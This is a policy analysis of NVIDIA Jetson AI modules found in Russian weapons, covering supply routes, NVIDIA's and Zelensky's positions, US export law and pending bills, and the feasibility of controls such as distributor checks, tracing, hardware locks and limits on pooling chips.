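Estimates of which countries the goods pass through depend on what researchers count. Adevărul's *Rusia a cumpărat produse Nvidia de peste 100 de milioane de euro* cites a finding by the ifo Institute, a German economic research group, that more than a third of the EU military products that reach Russia go through Turkey and 23 per cent through China. China ranks first in Yle's data, which counts companies selling NVIDIA products. A country with many one-time sellers could still account for less of the value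 than a country with a few large ones.

### What the recovered parts add

Unlike customs studies, which try to find the user of a shipment, studies of wreckage start with a known user and trace the parts back. The Kyiv School of Economics (KSE, 2023) found that a high share of the components in Russian drones came from countries that had imposed sanctions on Russia, and it listed the component makers and the companies involved in producing and supplying the drones. *Tracking the Components of Missiles and UAVs Used by Russia in Ukraine* (Hayes, 2025), a study with the investigators Conflict Armament Research, covers third-party intermediaries and sanctions evasion through East Asian markets. It covers Iran and North Korea as well as Russia, so the problem is neither new nor specific to AI hardware.

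The markings on the Jetson in the S-71M missile rule out the simplest innocent explanation, that Russia was using up old stock. OODA Loop's *Ukraine says Nvidia Jetson gear found in Russian S-71M missile* points out that NVIDIA closed its Russian offices and stopped direct sales in 2022, a year before that type of module came out. The chip itself is newer still. Dovhaniuk's *A microcomputer was discovered in the new Russian Monochrome missile* attributes the earlier of its two reported dates, March 2025, to Ukraine's own database. Even that date is three years after the invasion began.

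Dovhaniuk also says that the United States manufactured the module, which is probably a misunderstanding. In the similar entry for the Jetson in the Shahed drone, War & Sanctions lists the United States as the country of the manufacturer's headquarters, which is not necessarily where the board was assembled.

The "Made in China" stamp on the Molniya boards is also easy to misread, because it does not show that a Chinese company sold the boards to Russia. The stamp could be on NVIDIA's module, since some Jetson modules come from Chinese factories, or on another company's carrier board. A module made in China could have gone to a European distributor before it reached Russia.

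Labels on the outside are even less reliable. The V2U had Russian labels, but Ukrainian military intelligence said that the vast majority of its internal components came from China, including the engine, satellite-navigation unit, power supply and optics, according to Defence Blog. The drone's makers clearly had a working supply line for Chinese parts, and the Leetop computer may have come the same way. Leetop could have sold it to them directly, or they could have bought it from a trader who dealt in all these parts.

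A serial number is much better evidence because it may lead to the first sale. If NVIDIA's records show which distributor received a module, that distributor can look up its own customer, and so on down the chain. The search ends when someone has no records or refuses to share them. Ukraine has shared serial numbers with partner governments, but no complete trace of a Jetson is public.

### NVIDIA's position

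After the S-71M find, NVIDIA issued a statement, which Leong prints in full, describing Orin modules as "consumer-grade products" for students, developers and start-ups. The company says the modules are not available in Russia and cannot be traced after sale, and it promises "appropriate action" against any customer that violates American export controls.

A year earlier, in 2025, NVIDIA had told Tom's Hardware that if it discovered Jetson distributors were breaking the rules, it would "cut off their supply". The newer statement covers every customer but doesn't commit NVIDIA to any particular penalty. Neither statement mentions an attempt to trace the modules that Ukraine had recovered.

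The claim that Jetsons are not available in Russia fairly describes NVIDIA's own sales, but Russian buyers can still get them.

"Consumer-grade" is an odd description of Jetson computers, because industrial companies use them too, although anyone can buy a kit. NVIDIA's announcement of the Orin Nano 2 lists Cognex, which makes machine-vision systems for factories, and the construction-equipment maker Doosan Bobcat among the first companies to adopt or try it. Industrial customers are easier to trace than a student who buys one kit from a shop, because they usually have a contract and a record of repeat orders.

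NVIDIA's strongest point is that it can't follow second-hand sales. No maker of a €685 component knows where every unit is two years later, and NVIDIA has no commercial reason to want the Russian trade. Its worldwide sales since 2022 run to hundreds of billions of dollars, so Yle's figure of €100 million is well under a tenth of 1 per cent of them. But NVIDIA also wouldn't notice such a small share in its sales figures unless it looked for it. It does have some control before a resale, because it chooses its distributors and can set conditions in their contracts.

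Other chip makers have the same problem as NVIDIA. Tom's Hardware counts at least nine NVIDIA components in Ukraine's database, alongside parts from Texas Instruments, Analog Devices, Infineon and many others. Dovhaniuk reports that the weapons Russia fired in one night's attack in July contained 35,000 foreign components.

### Zelensky's argument and American law

Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, puts more of the responsibility on the company. In an interview with the American channel Newsmax, quoted in Interfax-Ukraine's *Якщо NVIDIA може зупинити потрапляння чипів до ракет РФ*, he argued that NVIDIA is responsible if it can keep its chips out of the markets that supply Russia but doesn't. When the interviewer asked whether the company could stop Russia, Zelensky said yes and asked it to do so.

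Most people would accept the principle. The dispute is over how much NVIDIA can control, and Zelensky offered no evidence on that in the quoted remarks. NVIDIA could probably stop supplying a distributor that repeatedly sold to suspicious customers, but it could hardly stop a bankrupt start-up from selling its old kits. The principle also applies to distributors and board makers, who are closer to the final buyer than NVIDIA and so may have a better chance of noticing a problem.

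American law depends more on what a company does and knows than on what it could do. UNN's *Russian companies purchased more than €100 million worth of Nvidia components* says that the law requires NVIDIA to verify the end users of its products, with fines for companies and possible criminal liability for their officials. Minfin describes the duty as covering only products under export restrictions. Both descriptions overstate the duty, because the law doesn't require a manufacturer to track every module through every later sale.

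BIS guidance generally lets an exporter rely on what the customer says if there are no warning signs. If there are warning signs, such as an order that makes no sense for the customer's business, the exporter must look into them before shipping. The exporter also must not proceed with a sale if it knows a violation is about to happen, even if its own customer is in a permitted country.

Since 2025 NVIDIA has known from published reports that some Jetsons end up in Russian weapons. That general awareness probably doesn't make its next sale to a German or Chinese distributor illegal. But if a serial number led back to a particular distributor, NVIDIA would have a specific reason to question that distributor's next order. If it kept supplying the distributor without asking, it would be in a weak position both under American law and on Zelensky's argument.

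Nobody has shown publicly that NVIDIA is in that position. Congress questioned NVIDIA's chief executive the same week Yle published its findings, but mainly about data-centre chips reaching China.

### Prosecutions, sanctions and lawsuits

The closest known prosecution is the case against Luminor's head, but it is unclear whether it concerns embedded modules. In September 2023 the US Treasury sanctioned Luminor and a related company, Siberica, over electronics exports to Russia. MTV Uutiset's *Liikevoitto 175-kertaistui viime vuonna* lists cameras for drones, optical filters and lithium batteries among their goods. Luminor's turnover had risen from €2 million to €14 million in a year, and its profit from about €2,000 to €353,000.

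American sanctions hurt those they target in Finland even though they aren't legally binding there. Finnish banks may drop a sanctioned customer to protect their own access to dollar payments, and smaller banks depend on larger ones that insist on the same policy.

That December, Finnish Customs' *Customs uncovers criminal case relating to circumvention of EU sanctions* (2023) described an investigation of two Finnish exporters, probably the same pair. The case involved more than €3 million of goods, including electronics, drones and defence equipment. The paperwork gave other destinations, but Customs suspected that the goods had ended up in Russia. MTV Uutiset reported in 2023 that Customs had opened just under 600 investigations into breaches of trade restrictions since the invasion, about 60 of them into aggravated offences.

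Leetop is the obvious company to ask about the embedded module, because its product was found in the Russian V2U drone. Ukrainian military intelligence published information about the drone's parts and supply sources, according to Odessa Journal's *Ukraine exposes Russian V2U drone tech and supply chain*. The product's presence in the drone doesn't prove that Leetop sold it to Russia or knew where it was going. A case against the company would need sales records, or evidence that it ignored warning signs. It is unclear whether any government has taken action against Leetop.

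Governments have acted more often against traders in electronic components generally. In 2024 the Council of the EU added 27 organisations to its list of those directly supporting Russia's arms industry, including some outside Russia that dealt in electronic components. European companies face tighter limits on what they may sell to listed organisations. BIS has also put Chinese electronics distributors on its Entity List. In November 2026 the European Commission set up a sanctions office, whose main task is to stop Russia getting banned goods and money through other countries, according to Adevărul.

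Victims have begun to test the manufacturers' responsibility in court. In December 2025 Ukrainian civilians sued Intel, AMD, Texas Instruments and the distributor Mouser in Texas, alleging that the companies had ignored signs that their chips were reaching Russian weapons. NVIDIA was not a defendant. Claimants in a similar case over a Jetson found in wreckage would also need to show which company sold the module, what that company knew at the time, and whether reasonable checks would have stopped the sale.

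## Whether tighter control of small modules would work

Sending a Jetson to Russia without a licence is already illegal. A tighter control could therefore help only by changing what happens in other countries, such as China and Turkey, where most buyers can get the modules without a licence and some pass them on. The case for extending licences or compulsory checks to those sales rests on four premises:

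1. The module gives a weapon something that matters.
2. Weapon makers cannot easily replace it.
3. Governments could enforce a control on cheap goods sold in large numbers.
4. The cost to robot makers, researchers and allied drone makers is acceptable.

### What a module adds to a weapon

Both armies in Ukraine jam radio links and satellite navigation, and a drone that depends on either can lose its way or its target. According to Deschide.md's *Cipuri americane NVIDIA, descoperite în rachetele și dronele rusești*, this is why Russian engineers choose the Jetson Orin, which can recognise images and guide the drone without an outside link.

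Russia does enormous damage without these modules. Most Shaheds fly to fixed coordinates, and only some Molniyas have AI. But the Molniya is enough to show that the modules make cheap drones more dangerous. A drone that needs no radio link can keep flying when radio links are jammed, and radio detectors can't warn people on the ground about it. The benefit for the S-71M missile is still a guess, because nobody has shown publicly what the Jetson did in it.

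### Whether Russia could use something else

Faragasso argues that Western firms may be the only makers of some drone parts, such as NVIDIA's modules, which would make those parts a choke point. Ukrainian military intelligence says in Censor.NET's *DIU has detected Nvidia Jetson in Russian "Monochrom" missile* that Russia still cannot fully replace foreign high-tech components with domestic ones. That is probably true, but Russia doesn't need domestic replacements if it can buy Chinese ones.

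The table compares the Orin NX with some alternatives, using the makers' published speeds. The score is total processing performance, the measure used in the American export rules.

| Computer | Published speed | Score | Software support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson Orin NX, 16 GB | 157 TOPS, sparse 8-bit | 628 | Very good: same tools as NVIDIA's larger chips |
| D-Robotics RDK S100 (Chinese robot board) | 80 TOPS | 640, if dense 8-bit | Own conversion tools, fewer users |
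| Raspberry Pi 5 with the 26-TOPS AI HAT+ (British hobby computer, Israeli accelerator) | 26 TOPS | 208, if dense 8-bit | Own conversion tools, many hobby users |
| Boards with the Rockchip RK3588 (Chinese) | 6 TOPS | 48, if dense 8-bit | Own conversion tools, many cheap boards |
| Jetson TX2 (2017) | 1.33 TFLOPS, 16-bit | 21 | NVIDIA's tools, but only older versions |
| AMD Kria K26 (programmable chip) | 1.4 TOPS | 11, if dense 8-bit | Hardest: engineers may have to design circuits too |

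Judged on speed alone, the case for tighter control looks weak. The Chinese RDK S100 is rated about as fast as the Orin NX, and the much slower TX2 was good enough for ZALA to use in the Lancet. Ukrainian companies also sell target-tracking guidance that runs on computers far cheaper than a Jetson.

Slower hardware also reduces a weapon's accuracy less than one would expect from the scores. The Orin NX processed 43.7 images per second in the test described earlier. At that rate, a missile flying at 200 metres per second moves 4.6 metres between images, and at 20 images per second it moves 10 metres. A drone flying at 30 metres per second moves only 1.5 metres between images at the lower rate, which is tolerable when the target is as large as a fuel tank.

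Software is the better argument for the premise. Most developers train their networks on NVIDIA hardware, and a Jetson can run them with few changes. For a Rockchip board, an engineer has to convert the network to Rockchip's own format, usually reduce its numbers to 8 bits, and check how much accuracy the network loses. If the accelerator doesn't support one of the network's operations, the ordinary processor has to run it, often much more slowly. The camera and navigation software may need rewriting too.

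But a drone maker pays that cost only once. After a team has made its software work on a Chinese board, copying it to the next thousand drones costs almost nothing. Russian engineers already have some relevant experience, since a Ukrainian report that Faragasso cites found a Xilinx Zynq, a programmable chip, in the same Lancet as the TX2. (Xilinx now belongs to AMD, so a designer who moved to its chips would still depend on an American company.)

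Russian weapon makers go to the trouble of obtaining the Jetson, a sanctioned module, even though cheaper Chinese boards are openly sold. This shows that they prefer it, and perhaps that they started with it and see no reason to change, but not that they depend on it. They don't need it for weapons that follow a target an operator has chosen, and they probably need it only temporarily for weapons that find a target without an operator.

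The American due-diligence rule for foundries might make substitution harder, apparently by accident. It covers Rockchip's RK3588 because the company designed the chip for an 8-nanometre process. Since January 2025, foundries have had to presume that such chips are advanced data-centre chips, and since November 2026 they have been unable to clear a Chinese designer's chip by counting its transistors. If BIS were slow to license these shipments, Chinese boards could become scarcer. But large numbers are already on the market, and a shortage would hurt far more makers of television boxes than makers of drones.

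### Enforcing a control on cheap goods

Tom's Hardware guesses from the wide availability of Orin NX modules that NVIDIA sells hundreds of thousands of them a year, if not millions. If Russia used 3,000 a month, enough for one in ten of the Molniyas that Ukraine reportedly shoots down each month, that would be 36,000 a year, or 3.6 per cent of annual sales of a million.

At the German shop price, those 36,000 modules would cost about €25 million. That is more than Russia's average yearly spending on all NVIDIA products, as calculated by the Finnish broadcaster Yle, so either the real number is smaller or many modules don't appear in the customs data. A smaller number of modules would be harder to find among legitimate orders.

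Modules are also easy to smuggle. Hundreds of bare modules would fit in a suitcase, and they don't need a special building to run. *Tracking AI Chips*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes large-scale smuggling of data-centre chips that undermines the American controls, even though those chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each.

The Lancet's electric motor illustrates how small modules might still reach Russia under tighter controls. It appears to be a Czech model that hobbyists use in model aircraft. According to Faragasso, the manufacturer told journalists that it had stopped selling to Russia in 2022 and that the motor had probably come through a third party. In some photographs, tape covers the maker's logo.

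Supporters of tighter control can argue that a weapons factory is easier to spot than a small-scale smuggler. It designs the mounting, power supply and software around one part, so it needs a steady supply of that part, through either large orders or many small ones. Governments have a reasonable chance of noticing large repeat orders, but small purchases and second-hand modules would not stand out in this way. Most of the suppliers that Yle found had shipped NVIDIA products to Russia only once, so Russian buyers already seem able to manage without one large supplier.

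### What a wider control would cost

A licence requirement would apply to many harmless sales. If 100,000 modules a year went abroad in orders of 50, exporters would have to file 2,000 applications a year, each for about €34,000 of goods. BIS expected 375 applications a year from its whole foundry rule, less than a fifth as many.

Tighter control would affect allied drone makers as well as universities and start-ups. Skydio's X10D, which the US Army buys, contains a Jetson Orin. A licence requirement on exports wouldn't affect Skydio's purchases in California, but a European competitor would have to wait for approval or design its drones around a different computer.

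On 13 August 2026, one day after Ukraine announced the find in the S-71M, BIS eased American export controls on many commercial drones and their parts. Arnold & Porter's *BIS Issues Final Rule Easing Drone Export Controls* (2026) describes this and new tariffs on imported drones as two measures to make the American drone industry more competitive. A government with that aim is unlikely to want to require a licence for every drone computer.

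Faragasso proposes a narrower but more severe measure, a complete ban on exporting certain critical parts to China, because China won't control what happens to them afterwards. The ban would hurt Chinese robot makers most at first. Many would presumably move to boards such as the RDK S100, which would give those boards more users and better software. That could weaken the best argument that the Jetson is hard to replace. Some Jetson modules also come from Chinese factories, so a ban on shipments from the United States wouldn't keep them out of China.

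The burden of a general licence requirement is therefore hard to justify. Checks on unusually large orders are much easier to defend because they would not affect a student buying one $249 kit.

### Why a lower speed limit would misfire

BIS could lower the performance threshold until it covered the modules found in the wreckage. It would also have to drop the exemption for chips not meant for data centres, because otherwise the modules would remain exempt.

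To cover the Orin NX, the limit would have to be 628 or less. The RTX 4060, a common gaming card, would then need a licence too. NVIDIA rates it at 242 TOPS with sparsity. The figure without sparsity is 121, and multiplying that by 8 bits gives a score of 968.

Many thin laptops would too. In Intel's 2024 laptop processor, the Core Ultra 9 288V, the graphics unit performs 67 trillion 8-bit operations per second and the neural accelerator performs another 48 trillion. The rule adds up the performance of the units in a chip, so the score is (67 + 48) × 8 = 920, assuming Intel's figures are for dense operations.

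The TX2 is a worse case, because it scores only 21 and the limit would have to be at least that low to cover it. Apple rates the neural accelerator in the iPhone 13 at 15.8 trillion operations per second. Even if those are only 8-bit operations, it scores 126, six times that limit. The PlayStation 4, a games console from 2013, performs 1.84 trillion 32-bit operations per second and scores 59. A rule that covered every computer found in a Lancet would cover most of the phones and consoles sold in the past decade.

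A limit on speed per watt wouldn't solve the problem, because it would catch laptops first. The Orin NX scores about 16 per watt at its 40-watt maximum, while the Intel processor scores about 25 per watt at its 37-watt maximum. Laptop makers, like drone makers, want a lot of computing from a small battery.

BIS could instead control a type of part, whatever its speed, as it does in the August 2026 drone rule. According to Steptoe's *Critical Updates to Certain US Export Controls for UAVs*, stricter controls still apply to a drone that contains certain thermal cameras, lasers or navigation sensors, so that an adversary can't buy a cheap drone to get the expensive part inside it. This works because thermal cameras and precision gyroscopes of that quality have relatively few everyday uses. An entry for "embedded AI modules" would cover warehouse robots and factory cameras, and a drone maker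 could avoid the control by using the circuit board from a phone.

### The bills in Congress

In early December 2026, three bills on chip exports were close to becoming law as part of the annual defence bill. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last of the lawmakers who needed to approve them had done so. None of the three bills appears to cover the Jetson Orin.

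The Chip Security Act is the most relevant bill, because it would make exporters of advanced AI chips prove that the chips had not been diverted. In June, Huizenga (2026) proposed adding a version to the House defence bill in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*. This version covers products in 3A090, 4A090 and the related .z entries, along with "functionally equivalent or substantially similar items". It excludes any product that its maker neither designs nor markets for data centres, and would require the Commerce Department to keep adjusting the definition so that it covers only data-centre products. These limits would make it hard for an official to stretch the "substantially similar" wording to cover a fast module. The original Senate bill, published by GovInfo, also defines its scope by codes such as 3A090, while an Orin NX has a different code, 5A992.c.

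The *AI OVERWATCH Act*, drafted by Banks, Warren and colleagues, would require a licence to sell covered chips to several countries, including Russia and China, and would ban sales of the fastest ones. It covers chips with a score of at least 1,600, and slower chips if their memory bandwidth is at least 1,400 gigabytes per second. An Orin NX has about 102. Like the BIS rule, 3A090, the bill excludes chips that aren't meant for data centres. The BIS exclusion only applies to chips that score below 4,800, but the bill's has no upper limit. 3A090 would therefore cover a future robot chip with a score of 5,000, but the bill would not.

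The Match Act concerns chipmaking machines. Eastland reports that the three bills changed little in the final negotiations, so the exclusions probably survived, but the final text had not yet appeared.

In August, Senator Elizabeth Warren called for congressional action over NVIDIA computers in Russian drones and wanted NVIDIA's chief executive to testify about how the company monitors its products, according to IANS's *US Senator calls for Congressional action over reports of Nvidia chips* (2026). In December she summed up the three bills as meaning, among other things, that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged". But if the exclusions survive, the bills won't require the chips in those drones to be tagged.

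### Distributor checks and quantity limits

The most practical proposal is Faragasso's, that manufacturers should make distributors check buyers and uses more carefully, and should sell the most sensitive parts directly if distributors won't. With direct sales, a single compliance department would see all the orders and could notice if four new companies gave the same delivery address. The report found several of the Lancet's parts on Alibaba, the Chinese online marketplace, where it says checks on customers are poor.

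Distributors could check buyers with little new technology. They would need a form, a record of serial numbers and staff to review both. BIS could extend its sample customer certificate to these modules, and could list them by name because their customs code also covers ordinary computers. The checks would fail if a buyer lied convincingly, or if an honest buyer later sold its surplus modules.

A quantity limit would let small orders through and require a licence or a closer check above some annual total. BIS included a similar limit for data-centre chips in the diffusion rule of January 2025. An exception let each buyer in most countries receive chips with up to 26.9 million in total processing performance a year without a licence. An Orin NX module has a total processing performance of 628, so the same allowance would cover nearly 43,000 of them. A limit for modules would therefore have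 to be based on the number of modules instead of their total processing performance.

If each buyer were limited to 50 modules a year, a Russian agent with 300 front companies could still obtain 15,000 a year. Sellers would also have to share their records to prevent one company from buying 50 modules from each of ten shops. The limit would make buying modules more work and leave more records for investigators, but it would not stop an agent who is already used to working through hundreds of suppliers.

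### Tracing modules from wreckage

Ukraine already collects the evidence that tracing requires. By August 2026 its military intelligence had identified 5,816 foreign-made components in 202 Russian weapon systems, according to Dagens PS's *Nvidia-chip hittat i rysk kryssningsrobot trots sanktionerna*. Tracing one module by its serial number can lead to others, because a distributor may have sold two hundred from the same batch to the same buyer.

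A weapon maker can prevent tracing by grinding off a module's markings, although the module may also store its serial number electronically. Tracing would also fail if a second-hand dealer had sold the module for cash.

Tracing also starts only after somebody has fired the weapon. It is useful for cutting off the next shipment, but only if the manufacturer and the governments act quickly. It does less harm to ordinary customers than any other option, and the manufacturer could begin without a new law.

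### Locks and registration

An activation lock, like the one that disables a stolen phone, would prevent a module from starting until its owner had registered it with the manufacturer. The closest published proposals concern data-centre chips. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviews 20 ways of building controls into hardware, including a design by James Petrie with thousands of small security blocks spread across a chip. Each block checks for a valid licence and cuts off essential circuits when the permitted amount of computing runs out.

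The circuits would be small. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks need fewer than 400 million. That is about half a per cent of the 80 billion transistors on an H100, and a little over 2 per cent of the roughly 17 billion on an Orin chip.

Time is a bigger obstacle. Controls of this sort that measure computing on the chip would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to reach enough chips, according to an estimate cited by Ansari. NVIDIA could add a simpler lock to the start-up software of new modules much sooner, but the modules already in circulation would stay unlocked.

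A lock would also work poorly against use in weapons. A front company in Shenzhen could register a module in its own name and then send it to Russia. The manufacturer could require monthly renewal, but an attack drone has to work for only one flight, which it could make before the licence expired. Frequent renewal would be a nuisance for owners of farm robots and survey drones that spend weeks offline, and a fault in the licence server could disable thousands of these machines.

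Ansari argues that such hardware should aim to reveal tampering and does not have to prevent it completely. That is sensible for a data centre that inspectors can visit. But nobody inspects an attack drone before it is used, so a Russian engineer who has broken the lock has little reason to care whether the damage shows.

Registration without a lock would be easier to introduce and would help investigators who recover a serial number, but a buyer with something to hide could leave the module unregistered or give a false name. The Chip Security Act wouldn't provide either measure. It excludes these modules, and Huizenga's text specifies that the law doesn't direct the Commerce Department to require kill switches or geofencing, which disables a device outside a permitted area. It would let the department keep a register of where each covered chip is and who uses it. Rehman (2026), a self-described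 non-expert, fairly complains in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that this register is optional.

### Location verification

Under Huizenga's version of the Chip Security Act, a company could show where its chips are through on-site audits, statements from a trusted company, or a "ping". For a ping, a server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply arrives within four milliseconds, the chip is at most 400 kilometres from the server, because the signal has to travel there and back. A slow reply doesn't show that the chip is farther away, since the network may be busy.

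Industry statements conflict on whether tracking would work. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says NVIDIA staff told him privately that the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to questions about his account. Eastland reports that the company announced at the end of November that it would require foreign customers that rent out AI computing to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors' locations.

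None of this would work well for a module in a drone. A data-centre chip stays in one building with a permanent connection, so a missing reply is suspicious. A Jetson may be offline for innocent reasons, such as sitting in a drawer for a year or working in a mine. If 5 per cent of a million modules stopped replying, investigators would have 50,000 cases, nearly all of them innocent. A drone maker could also keep the module off the internet from the day it arrived and install the software from a memory card, so that it never sent a reply.

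### Pressure on board makers

The V2U's computer came from Leetop, which built it around an NVIDIA module. NVIDIA could refuse to supply board makers that won't say who their customers are, and BIS could add a board maker to the Entity List if it had evidence of sales to Russia. There are fewer board makers than final buyers, and they often know what machine they are designing for, so pressure on them could work better than more paperwork for shops.

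The pressure would work only where a board maker is involved. Ukraine's database identifies the computer in the MS001 Shahed as NVIDIA's Orin Nano developer kit, which comes with a carrier board and so doesn't need one from another company. A drone maker that can design a flight controller can probably design a carrier board too, especially since NVIDIA publishes the design files for its own. A listed company can also reappear under another name. Listing Leetop without proof that it knew where its computers were going could punish a company that a trader had deceived.

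### Price, delay and supply

None of these options would stop Russia from getting the modules, because a weapon needs only one, second-hand ones are easy to find, and the seller cannot switch off those already abroad. Tighter controls could more realistically raise the price, but the effect would depend on the weapon. If tighter checks tripled the German shop price, each module would cost about €1,370 more. Estimates put the cost of a Shahed in the tens of thousands of dollars, so the increase would add only a few per cent, and it would make little difference to the design of a cruise missile. On a cheap drone such as the Molniya, the computer may already be one of the most expensive parts, so the increase could persuade the maker to put it in fewer drones or use a slower board.

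Switching to a slower board could also plausibly take months, because engineers would have to convert the software, test it in flight and find out what it no longer recognises. That delay would help only if Ukraine used it, for example to set up acoustic sensors and radar in cities where people still rely on radio detectors. The gain would be largely one-off, because a drone maker that has learned to use Chinese boards has no need to go back to NVIDIA.

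## Whether many small chips could add up to computing power that matters

A drone needs one module, but a developer training a large model needs hundreds or thousands of chips. A buyer who can't get data-centre accelerators might try to replace them with hardware that needs no licence. About 25 Orin NX modules or four Jetson Thors equal one H100 in total processing performance, but how much of its work they could do depends on the job.

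### Four jobs of very different sizes

Serving a model means running it for users after it has been trained. Fine-tuning means adjusting a trained model with a fairly small amount of new data. Training a model from scratch takes far more computing, and the largest models need more than a hundred times as much as a mid-sized one.

The table shows estimates of the hardware needed for three of these jobs. The estimates assume that every chip reaches 40 per cent of its dense 16-bit speed, which is a good result in a data centre, and that the links between chips add no delay. The table omits serving because it depends more on memory than on arithmetic.

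| Job | Operations | H100s | Jetson Thor T5000s | Orin NX modules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens | 5 × 10¹⁷ | 1, for 20 minutes | 1, for 77 minutes | 1, for 17 hours |
| Train that model on 15 trillion tokens in 100 days | 7 × 10²³ | 210 | 800 | 11,000 |
| Train a frontier model in 100 days | 10²⁶ or more | 29,000 | 110,000 | 1.5 million |

About half of the Orin NX's legal score comes from its two small engines, which can't train models. Matching an H100 in training therefore takes about 51 modules, rather than the 25 you would expect from the score.

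Fine-tuning needs little or no pooling of chips. LoRA, the least demanding common method, keeps the original parameters fixed and trains a small set of extra ones, perhaps 40 million for a model of this size. With the original parameters compressed to 4 bits, the job fits in the memory of one Orin NX. Training a frontier model, by contrast, might take more Orin NX modules than NVIDIA sells in a year, even if the links between them were perfect. It is less clear whether pooled modules could serve large models or train mid-sized ones.

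### What the chip rules add together

The Bureau of Industry and Security added performance density to its chip rules in 2023 because buyers could have combined many smaller data-centre chips to match a restricted one. It had learned that some uncontrolled chips were nearly as good for training AI models as the controlled ones.

The density test brings small, efficient chips onto the control list, but it applies to each chip separately and doesn't limit how many anyone may buy. Suppose a company cut the H100 design into eight equal chips. Each would score 1,978 and keep the H100's density of 19.4, so 3A090.a would cover it if the company sold it for data centres. If the company cut the design into ten equal chips, each would score 1,582, just under the lowest threshold, and 3A090 wouldn't cover it at any density.

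CSET's second reason for the density measure is that officials probably wanted to lower the speed threshold to 1,600 without catching discontinued data-centre chips. Density roughly indicates how modern a chip is, so it let them exclude the older, less efficient ones.

CSET also says that when several chips share a circuit board, exporters must calculate the score for the whole board, because the regulations define an integrated circuit very broadly. On that reading, eight Orin NX processors soldered to one board would score 5,024 and exceed the 4,800 limit for hardware that isn't meant for data centres. The eCFR's entry for computers seems to assess chips individually, since its test is whether "any" of the chips inside reaches a threshold. A maker of such a board should ask BIS which reading applies. The difference wouldn't affect ordinary Jetson modules, because each has its own board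 and plugs into a socket.

Under either reading, each board in a rack counts separately. Ansari observes that the controls are based on the assumption that restricted buyers can't get equivalent computing power by combining weaker chips, but do nothing to prevent them from doing so.

An American executive order of October 2023 did apply to whole clusters. According to Ansari, it imposed reporting duties on cloud companies with clusters above both 10²⁰ operations per second and 100 gigabits per second of networking. Reaching 10²⁰ operations per second would take about 100,000 H100s. A cluster of Orin NX modules using their built-in Ethernet ports would have fallen below the networking threshold at any size. The Trump administration revoked the order in January 2025.

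### Earlier limits on whole computers

Governments had to decide how to count pooled processors long before AI chips existed. From 1991 to 2006, the United States rated computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) and repeatedly had to raise its limits as ordinary computers improved. One rule in the Federal Register (2002) raised a control level from 6,500 to 28,000 MTOPS, citing rapid technological advances.

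The rating also exaggerated the power of machines built from ordinary processors, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006). Calculating the rating sometimes required confidential design details, and even with them experts disagreed on the result. The United States and Japan proposed a replacement rating to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinates export controls. The other members accepted it in December 2005, and the United States adopted it in April 2006 through the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006).

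Entry 4A003 still uses the replacement, adjusted peak performance, which is measured in weighted teraflops. For each processor, the exporter multiplies the clock speed by the number of 64-bit additions and multiplications per cycle, then by 0.9 for vector processors, a type found in specialised supercomputers, or by 0.3 for all others. The exporter then adds up the results for all the processors.

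The exporter adds processors together only if they share memory or work through specially designed hardware. The guide shows how much this matters with the two machines below, which both use AMD Opteron processors at 2.6 gigahertz.

| Machine | Processors | Connection | Adjusted peak performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cray XT3 supercomputer | 1,024 | Cray's own network | 1.6 |
| Cluster of ordinary servers | 1,024, four to a server | Gigabit Ethernet | 0.00624 |

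The limit at the time was 0.75, so the Cray was rated at more than twice the limit and the cluster at less than 1 per cent of it. The cluster's rating would have stayed the same with a million processors, because an Ethernet cluster has the same rating as its fastest server. The same rule applies to clusters that use InfiniBand, a faster standard network that now connects many AI data centres.

A thousand Jetsons on Ethernet would therefore count as one Jetson under 4A003, so even a much lower limit than today's wouldn't affect them. The exception made sense in 2006 because anyone could buy ordinary servers and a network switch, and many scientific calculations ran badly on such clusters.

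### PlayStations in missiles and supercomputers

Japan restricted exports of the PlayStation 2 in 2000 over a concern close to the present one about Jetsons in weapons. The Los Angeles Times' *Sony's High-Tech Playstation2 Will Require Military Export License* connects the restrictions with missile guidance, in which a camera on the missile sends pictures to an operator. The restrictions are sometimes remembered instead as an attempt to stop people from building supercomputers out of games consoles. Exporting the console without permission could bring up to five years in prison or a fine of $18,900.

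Japan's trade ministry first controlled exports of the PlayStation 2 in March because of its encryption, then added a restriction in April over its possible use in weapons, as Hong reported for the games-industry site Gamasutra. Sony would have needed a licence to export more than one console at a time, because the legal limit for possible military technology was $472. The ministry later reclassified the console as a general-purpose product and simplified the procedure. By the time the restrictions made the news, Sony had sold 1.4 million consoles in Japan.

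Later that year, WorldNetDaily, an American news site, reported that Iraq had bought about 4,000 PlayStation 2s and might link them for military computing. The report relied on unnamed intelligence sources, and no public evidence has confirmed it.

Researchers did later build clusters of consoles. In 2003 the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois linked about 70 PlayStation 2s for roughly $50,000, but each had only 32 megabytes of memory, which limited what the cluster could do. The US Air Force built a far more useful one in 2010 from 1,760 PlayStation 3s, 168 graphics processors and 84 ordinary servers. It cost about $2 million and could perform 500 trillion operations per second, roughly as many as one H100 can now perform at slightly lower precision.

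The Air Force used its cluster for work such as processing radar images, where each console could handle one piece of an image without constantly exchanging data with the others. The cluster also depended on Sony allowing the consoles to run Linux. In 2010 Sony issued a software update that removed this ability, so updated consoles were no longer useful as replacements.

### Twenty-five modules against one H100

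The table compares groups of modules with about the same total processing performance as an H100. The H100's speed and memory figures appear in *Hardware Assumptions and Units*, a reference page for engineers. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, or $31,000 each.

| | One H100 | 25 Orin NX modules | Four Jetson Thor T5000s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total processing performance | 15,824 | 15,700 | 16,560 |
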